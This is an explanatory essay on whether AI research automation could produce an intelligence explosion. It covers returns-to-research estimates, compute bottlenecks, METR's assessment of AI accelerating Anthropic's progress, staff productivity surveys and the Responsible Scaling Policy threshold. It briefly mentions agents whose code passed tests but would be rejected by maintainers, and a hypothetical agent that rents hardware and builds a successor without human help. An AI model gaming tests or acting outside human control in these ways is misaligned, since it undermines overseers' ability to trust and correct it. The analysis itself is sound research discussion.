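Small errors in estimating n matter most near the threshold. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The second takes 12.4 months if n is 0.95 and 11.6 months if n is 1.05. A thousandfold gain takes 11.7 years with the lower exponent and 8.6 years with the higher one. Yet the equation predicts infinite capability after about 29 years with the higher exponent, and never with the lower one. Current measures of AI progress are much too rough to distinguish between these exponents.

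The dates a model produces also depend heavily on how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares five scenarios that differ only in feedback strength. Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. The paper presents these results as illustrations, since no direct measurement shows which strength is realistic.

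The elasticity framework makes weaker assumptions because it allows the strength of the feedback to change over time. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is currently too weak for progress to accelerate by itself, but is probably getting stronger. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A total below 1 for today's models would therefore not rule out acceleration with a later generation.

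## Do measured research returns reach that strength?

No laboratory has handed all its research over to AI, so estimates of the returns to research, r, mostly come from research by people. When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2. If AI took over that research and r stayed the same, progress would accelerate, because r would be above the threshold of 1.

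The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which compared growth in several industries with the research effort behind it. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that steady growth has required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The same study is the source of Thorstad's figure for computer chips, an 18-fold rise between 1971 and 2014 in the effort needed for each doubling.

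This means that progress would slow down if the number of researchers stayed the same, but not that r is below 1. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. Falling research productivity is therefore weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it first appears. The returns for AI software may also be quite different from those for chips.

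### What returns has software research had?

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated r for several kinds of software. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put it at 0.83 for chess programs, with a standard error of 0.15. The table shows the central estimates, with uncertainty ranges for three of the fields.

| Field | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) |
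| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Solving logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the number of researchers is a poor measure of effort because it doesn't reflect changes in their ability or in how much compute each one has.

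Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on several of these figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and also looked at algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though they warned against putting much weight on this estimate.

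Eth and Davidson then allowed for gains that the efficiency figures leave out. Better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so might new capabilities. Their best guess was an r between 1 and 4. But compute grew throughout the period they studied, and some of the progress probably depended on that growth. For a laboratory with fixed hardware, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, so progress could either accelerate or slow down.

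Progress could be fast even with an r below 1. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a year. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 37% less time than the last.

### Gains that need ever larger training runs

These estimates depend on how fast software has been improving, which is hard to measure. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 3 each year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that it falls by a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. If research effort triples each year, replacing the first estimate with the second raises r from 1 to 2.1.

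The range is so wide partly because companies publish little about the compute they use, and estimates based on only a few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would put the efficiency gain at fivefold a month, or about 240-million-fold a year.

Some gains also come from copying larger models. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of an older model, BERT, with only 3% of BERT's training compute, but somebody had to train BERT first. Copying a larger model reproduces existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't give researchers a way to go beyond them.

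A more serious problem for the intelligence explosion is that some improvements raise efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency at that scale, while an earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

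The most important change was from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the amount of training compute typical of notable models in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 1,300-fold, which leaves only a factor of 2.6 for everything else.

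Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as companies trained larger models. Compared with an LSTM of equal performance, each year's best models would have looked more efficient than the previous year's, even without new ideas. This kind of progress would stop if compute were fixed, so an r that includes it is too high for a laboratory whose AI researchers can't get more hardware.

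The size of the overestimate is unclear. The experiments used at most about 10^18 calculations, but the conclusions are about training runs 100,000 times larger. The calculation also omits gains from better data and from post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Ho points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale. Even so, Ho came to think a software-only explosion was less likely, because losing the growth in compute seemed to outweigh the higher estimate of software progress.

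### Is today's feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each improvement in current models speeds up research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. They calculated that progress accelerates by itself if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

To get this threshold, they assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so r is 1 and research productivity has to rise as fast as efficiency just to keep progress at the same pace. They then converted ECI points to efficiency using the trend across models, where multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) has gone with a rise of about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, one point takes an efficiency gain of 1/6.5, or about 15% in continuously compounded terms.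 Progress will therefore speed up if each point makes research more than 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

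The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain from each new point has been rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average is.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of threefold, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would mean a lower r and a higher threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore only weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

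### Why a later estimate is more favourable

In October 2026, Tadepalli used historical trends to estimate separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must exceed 1 in his model. His estimate for efficiency was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability it was 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The efficiency figure is the growth rate of AI's running efficiency divided by the growth rate of laboratory staff. Better algorithms increase the work that the same compute can do about 2.5-fold each year, and the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In continuously compounded terms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

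Half the weight in the 0.92 figure comes from the fall in the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a set of science questions, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The rest comes from three estimates based on training, including the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale. That part is only about 9% a year, and using it alone would put the return near 0.1.

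The capability figure is based on METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days between 2023 and 2025. Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The remaining human work limits how much AI can speed up research overall, so the limit rises quickly as that work shrinks.

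The 60% figure is fragile because it depends on how common very long tasks are, and Tadepalli had only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. If long tasks are as common as the low end of his range implies, and extra AI work cannot make up for any shortage of human work, the return for capability falls from 3.45 to about 0.5.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The return for capability was above 1 in 85% of them and the return for efficiency in 56%, but both were above 1 in 49%. That last figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so he does not treat it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

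Tadepalli's result looks more favourable to an explosion than Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, mainly because it describes a time when AI does more of the research. The efficiency return on research effort is similar in both, at 1 for Cunningham and colleagues and 1.07 for Tadepalli. Cunningham and colleagues use the help that engineers report from current models, which implies that a 1% gain in efficiency now makes research about 0.56% more productive. Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, when AI can do almost every task. If AI's abilities have kept pace by then, a 1% gain in efficiency adds almost 1% to research. The feedback could therefore be too weak today and still become strong enough if the trends continue.

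### Can more researchers make up for fixed hardware?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. If he counted it as research effort, measured effort would grow faster, and the return for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.8. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

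If researchers can replace experiments with more careful thought, millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on fixed hardware. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes.

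Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies use 2% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can keep raising output even if compute is fixed, but when it is below 1, output hits a limit. With an elasticity below 1, software progress could accelerate without more hardware only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. In that case, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI.

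Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current models, which have become much more expensive to train. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding any number of researchers without adding experiments would have no effect.

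The data cannot show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This means assuming that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, which is a serious weakness in a test of how much those experiments matter.

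Forethought had already offered several replies to the general objection. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on models that good. This helps less if experiments have to keep up with the best models, because a laboratory would use the same algorithms to make its best models more capable.

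Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version assumes that AI researchers would be no better than people at learning from small experiments. If AI researchers were much better, they could avoid much of the bottleneck. They could also find more bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs sooner.

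AI researchers surveyed for AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress, expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If progress were proportional to the number of experiments, it would be 90% slower. This suggests that compute is not a hard limit for today's teams, but a team that loses 90% of its compute can drop its least useful experiments. A million AI systems doing research on the same machines would soon run out of experiments to drop.

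METR has found that extra AI labour can stop helping even on a small project. It had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People could keep finding improvements for about $2,500 per further 1%. The agents' results come from a single run, so they only hint that a shortage of good ideas, as well as a shortage of hardware, could hold AI researchers back.

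### How far could software improve without new hardware?

In August 2025, Forethought estimated how much progress would follow if AI fully automated AI research while compute stayed fixed. It gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year. Three years is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. It gave about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one year. Forethought believed 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI.

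The estimate starts by replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought assumed that this would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The pace after that would depend on r, which Forethought estimated by adjusting the figure for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
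| None (Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Add gains from post-training | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before AI fully automates research | 1.2 |

Forethought's final range for r was 0.4 to 3.6. Several steps in the estimate are largely guesses, and any one of them could move r across the threshold. For example, the correction for hardware scale cuts r by about 44%, from 3 to 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues later attributed 88% of the gains they could explain, in logarithmic terms, to changes that depend on scale. An 88% cut at this step would take r from 3 to about 0.4. Their calculation leaves out too much to justify a cut that large, but Forethought's correction may be too small.

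Forethought also had to guess how far software could improve before it reached a limit. A human brain performs about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime, and Forethought assumed that training an AI system that could automate research would take 10^28. This suggested that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. Forethought then added guesses about how much better than the brain a machine could learn, for instance from better teaching material. The total was between 6 and 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Software has never improved by nearly that much on a fixed task, and Forethought itself calls the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty.

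Ho is more sceptical about very large gains, giving about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automated research. Forethought's 60% estimate, however, depends less on r than one might expect. Forethought assumes that software has recently provided half of all AI progress, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years of software progress at the recent rate. A laboratory that worked eight times as fast would achieve that in nine months, even if it never accelerated again. The eightfold figure is based mainly on small surveys of AI researchers and simple calculations. Forethought chose it as a cautious value because most of its methods gave higher figures.

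## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forethought had to guess how much faster research would go if AI did all of it. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, and in the autumn of 2026 METR tried to measure the effect at one of them, Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

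### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most details about AI and its risks have come from AI companies, so an outside assessment with this much access is valuable.

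The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with that between March 2024 and October 2025, and included unreleased Anthropic models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier trend at about 15. The size of the speed-up depends on the method of analysis.

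| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the real speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

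*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up in AI progress. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and the current pace would be about 1.7 times what it would be without AI.

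Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help its competitors move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusion and little of the reasoning behind it. METR also says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team that saw all of it might have reached a different conclusion.

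The finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. A model can improve quickly at these without its usefulness growing as fast. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which recent agents wrote code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

### Other explanations for the doubling

In 2024, AI companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning (practice on problems with checkable answers) to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of these reasoning models.

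In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's doubling may be a delayed version of the 2024 speed-up. That speed-up was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, when their rate roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, its similarity to OpenAI's is a curious coincidence.

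This is a good objection, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed in late 2025. The public scores cannot settle the matter, because a better training method could raise the rate of progress for as long as help from AI could. However, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still gave AI most of the credit for the current pace. They were in a much better position to judge than anyone working from public scores.

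Another possibility is that a single model made the year look exceptional. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate before and after. The unreleased models make that less plausible. When dprkay fitted a jump and a change of slope together, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one.

A one-off jump in scores would have very different consequences from a faster pace of progress. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year, a single model that adds an extra 14 will bring that year's gain to 29. The next year should bring 15 points again if this was a one-off jump, but another 29 if the pace has nearly doubled.

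### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have made the company's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose better methods and extra training compute each accounted for half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If methods accounted for two-thirds of past progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

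Cotra assumes that finding better methods depends equally on labour and experiments, so the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. Tripling that rate would take a ninefold rise in productivity. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that productivity would have to rise roughly tenfold.

A tenfold rise is a much bigger change than giving each researcher nine assistants, who would need instructions and get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anyone who finds that implausible can conclude instead that AI caused less of the doubling than METR thinks. It therefore matters how productive Anthropic's researchers are.

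### Eight times the code

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reports that a typical engineer at the company adds eight times as much code to its shared codebase each day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Researchers also have to choose experiments, interpret the results and discuss them with colleagues, and more code does not automatically speed up that work.

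Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 what the rise might mean for research. The simplest version of the model is

U = M^β

M is how many times as much code researchers produce, β is the share of their time they used to spend coding, and U is how many times as productive they are overall. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The rest of the work might hold the gain below this, but Kwa concludes that research does not need code and other work in fixed proportions. If it did, and coding took no time at all, researchers who had spent half their day coding could do twice as much of the other work. They would then need only twice as much code, but they produced eight times as much.

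Kwa then varied σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Overall productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The result barely changes with σ. If σ is low, AI must have made coding extremely fast to explain so much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, researchers produce more code partly by spending more time on it, so AI has increased their output per hour of coding by less. These two effects almost cancel out when M is near 7.4, and 8 happens to be close to that. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

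The calculation may overstate how useful the extra code is, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, a very rough central figure, leaves a 4.4-fold rise and lowers the productivity estimate to about 2. Researchers may also build tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, or write code because it has become more fun, but Kwa's model assumes that they divide their time in whatever way is best for research.

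Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, so some of the extra code is probably worth little. But Kwa's main estimate leaves out help with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

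### Can researchers judge their own productivity?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By autumn, staff were informally reporting about twelvefold gains, according to Cotra. Kwa reports that METR's survey of a wider range of engineers and researchers found an average gain of around twofold.

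People may mean different things when they give these figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict meaning, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. A researcher who produces four times as many charts and scripts might honestly answer "four" even if their research isn't going four times as fast.

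METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. The survey was small, with coarse answer options and poor framing, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as negative. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but it based this view on other evidence, including its own tests.

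The best reason to distrust self-ratings is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on only some tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial tested tools that are now very old, so it is weak evidence of how useful today's models are. It is better evidence that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, although Kwa thinks the developers got this wrong partly because they had little experience with AI, which is not true of Anthropic's staff.

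METR tried again in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they do not trust the new data. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers would have benefited most, the trial would underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The refusals suggest that developers now value AI highly, but METR still has no reliable measurement of how much faster AI makes them.

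The next table puts the estimates into Cotra's simple model, assuming that methods previously accounted for half of all progress. It leaves out the extra difficulty of later ideas.

| Researchers' productivity | Improvement of methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Kwa, coding agents only) | 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 4 times (Anthropic's March poll) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
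| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times (informal reports in autumn) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Kwa's estimate would explain about a third of a doubling, while the autumn reports would explain all of it. Some of the difference is real, because Anthropic had better models by autumn. But under this model, researchers would have to be almost seven times as productive for AI to cause even 80% of the doubling. No controlled experiment has shown a gain close to that. The required gain would be smaller if research depended less on experiments than Cotra assumes.

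### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets this threshold when its overall progress reaches, or is about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause.

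During 2026, Anthropic's statements placed it closer and closer to that threshold. In April it said it was "well short of" a lasting doubling due to AI, in a passage that Kwa quotes from the documentation for Mythos Preview. In its August risk report, it said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. In early November, it said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

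The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speedup in progress was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

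In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use in July posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated R&D. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra believes that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, which is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimates. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as before, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic's August statement was instead about progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, and METR's figures imply that it is only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore have been right in August and still be over the threshold. If the true speed-up is closer to the 1.4 times that METR found with all developers included, progress has not doubled on either comparison.

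### Have discoveries sped up elsewhere?

If AI is making research much faster, discoveries should arrive faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for such a speedup in public records of security flaws, mathematics and algorithms.

The clearest change is in security. Developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of the 39. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. But many of the new finds are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. The number of flaws attackers are known to have used has also grown much more slowly than the number disclosed, although attacks may come later.

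Mathematics has probably sped up as well, but this is harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server almost doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743 a month, though this count doesn't measure their quality. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped to solve three of them in 2026, one of them only in part. The study came out before the Navier–Stokes proof and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which greatly strengthen the case that mathematics has sped up.

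METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to AI research. It examined seven long-running records, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and none of the gain is known to come from AI. An AI system cut the record for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

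This fits poorly with the idea that AI has greatly sped up the search for better training methods, and METR calls it "somewhat of a puzzle". Companies may be keeping their best methods secret. Anthropic has also limited the help its public Fable 5 model gives with building frontier language models, so outsiders may not get the same benefit as its staff. Another possible reason is that people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws. METR lists these explanations without testing them. For now, the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes almost entirely from inside the companies.

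### People still choose the direction

The help that Anthropic describes is strongest once somebody has set a goal. In one test, the company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

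Anthropic also tested whether models could choose the next step in an investigation. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

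In a more ambitious experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

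Anthropic probably has a feedback loop in which AI helps people build better AI. That does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was adding staff and compute throughout the period METR studied. Even a lasting doubling in pace would be a one-time increase unless the faster progress caused further increases.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought concludes from the assessment that better models seem to add much more research labour than he had expected. He also takes it as evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But a shortage of compute could still limit progress to a few times its current speed. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely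 than he did before, but that it "could still go either way".

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If AI had gone from giving Anthropic's researchers no help to making them ten times as productive while the company's index rose by 29 points, their productivity would have grown by about 8% per point. If the two indexes have similar scales, this is well below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated would be needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but slightly above the 7% that would be enough if software were improving tenfold a year. The researchers already had some help from AI at the start of the period, so the real gain per point was probably smaller.

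## How much should the lack of a demonstration count?

METR's findings at Anthropic are not an existence proof, and nobody else has provided one. Sceptics see the missing example as a strong reason for doubt. Believers reply that there would probably be no example yet even if they were right. The two sides disagree about how likely that is, and simple arithmetic shows how much the answer matters.

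### What a missing example does to the odds

Suppose someone starts by giving a 50% chance that AI systems can improve themselves far beyond the human level without human help. If this is impossible, no genuine example will ever appear. If it is possible, there is still some probability, q, that nobody would have seen an example by now. By Bayes' theorem, the lack of an example changes the 50% to

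0.5 × q / (0.5 × q + 0.5)

Belief falls only to 44% if q is 80%, but to 17% if q is 20%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured q. But two people who start with the same belief and agree on all the facts about today's AI could still end up far apart if they disagree about q.

The starting point matters too. Thorstad, who wants strong evidence for any claim of sustained rapid growth, would start well below 50%.

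| Belief before considering the missing example | If q is 80% | If q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% |

A missing example can be very strong evidence. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, one reader considered aliens that eat stars. If there were any within radio range, we would almost certainly see stars disappearing, and we don't. If the chance of seeing no stars disappear despite such aliens being there (q) is 1%, a 50% belief in them would fall to about 1%.

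The right value of q depends on the exact claim. If an agent on sale today could earn enough to cover its costs, rent hardware and build a better successor, somebody would probably have noticed by now, because many people run such agents and would be glad if they made money. So q is low for this claim, and the missing example counts heavily against it. The missing example counts for much less against the claim that a laboratory's agents could do this after a few more generations of models, and for almost nothing against the claim that some machine could do it eventually.

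### Why there might be no example yet

The main reason to expect no example so far is that AI systems have only recently become able to do research. Good published his argument in 1965, but for almost all the time since, no program could have carried out its first step. The lack of an example from those years therefore isn't evidence against self-improvement.

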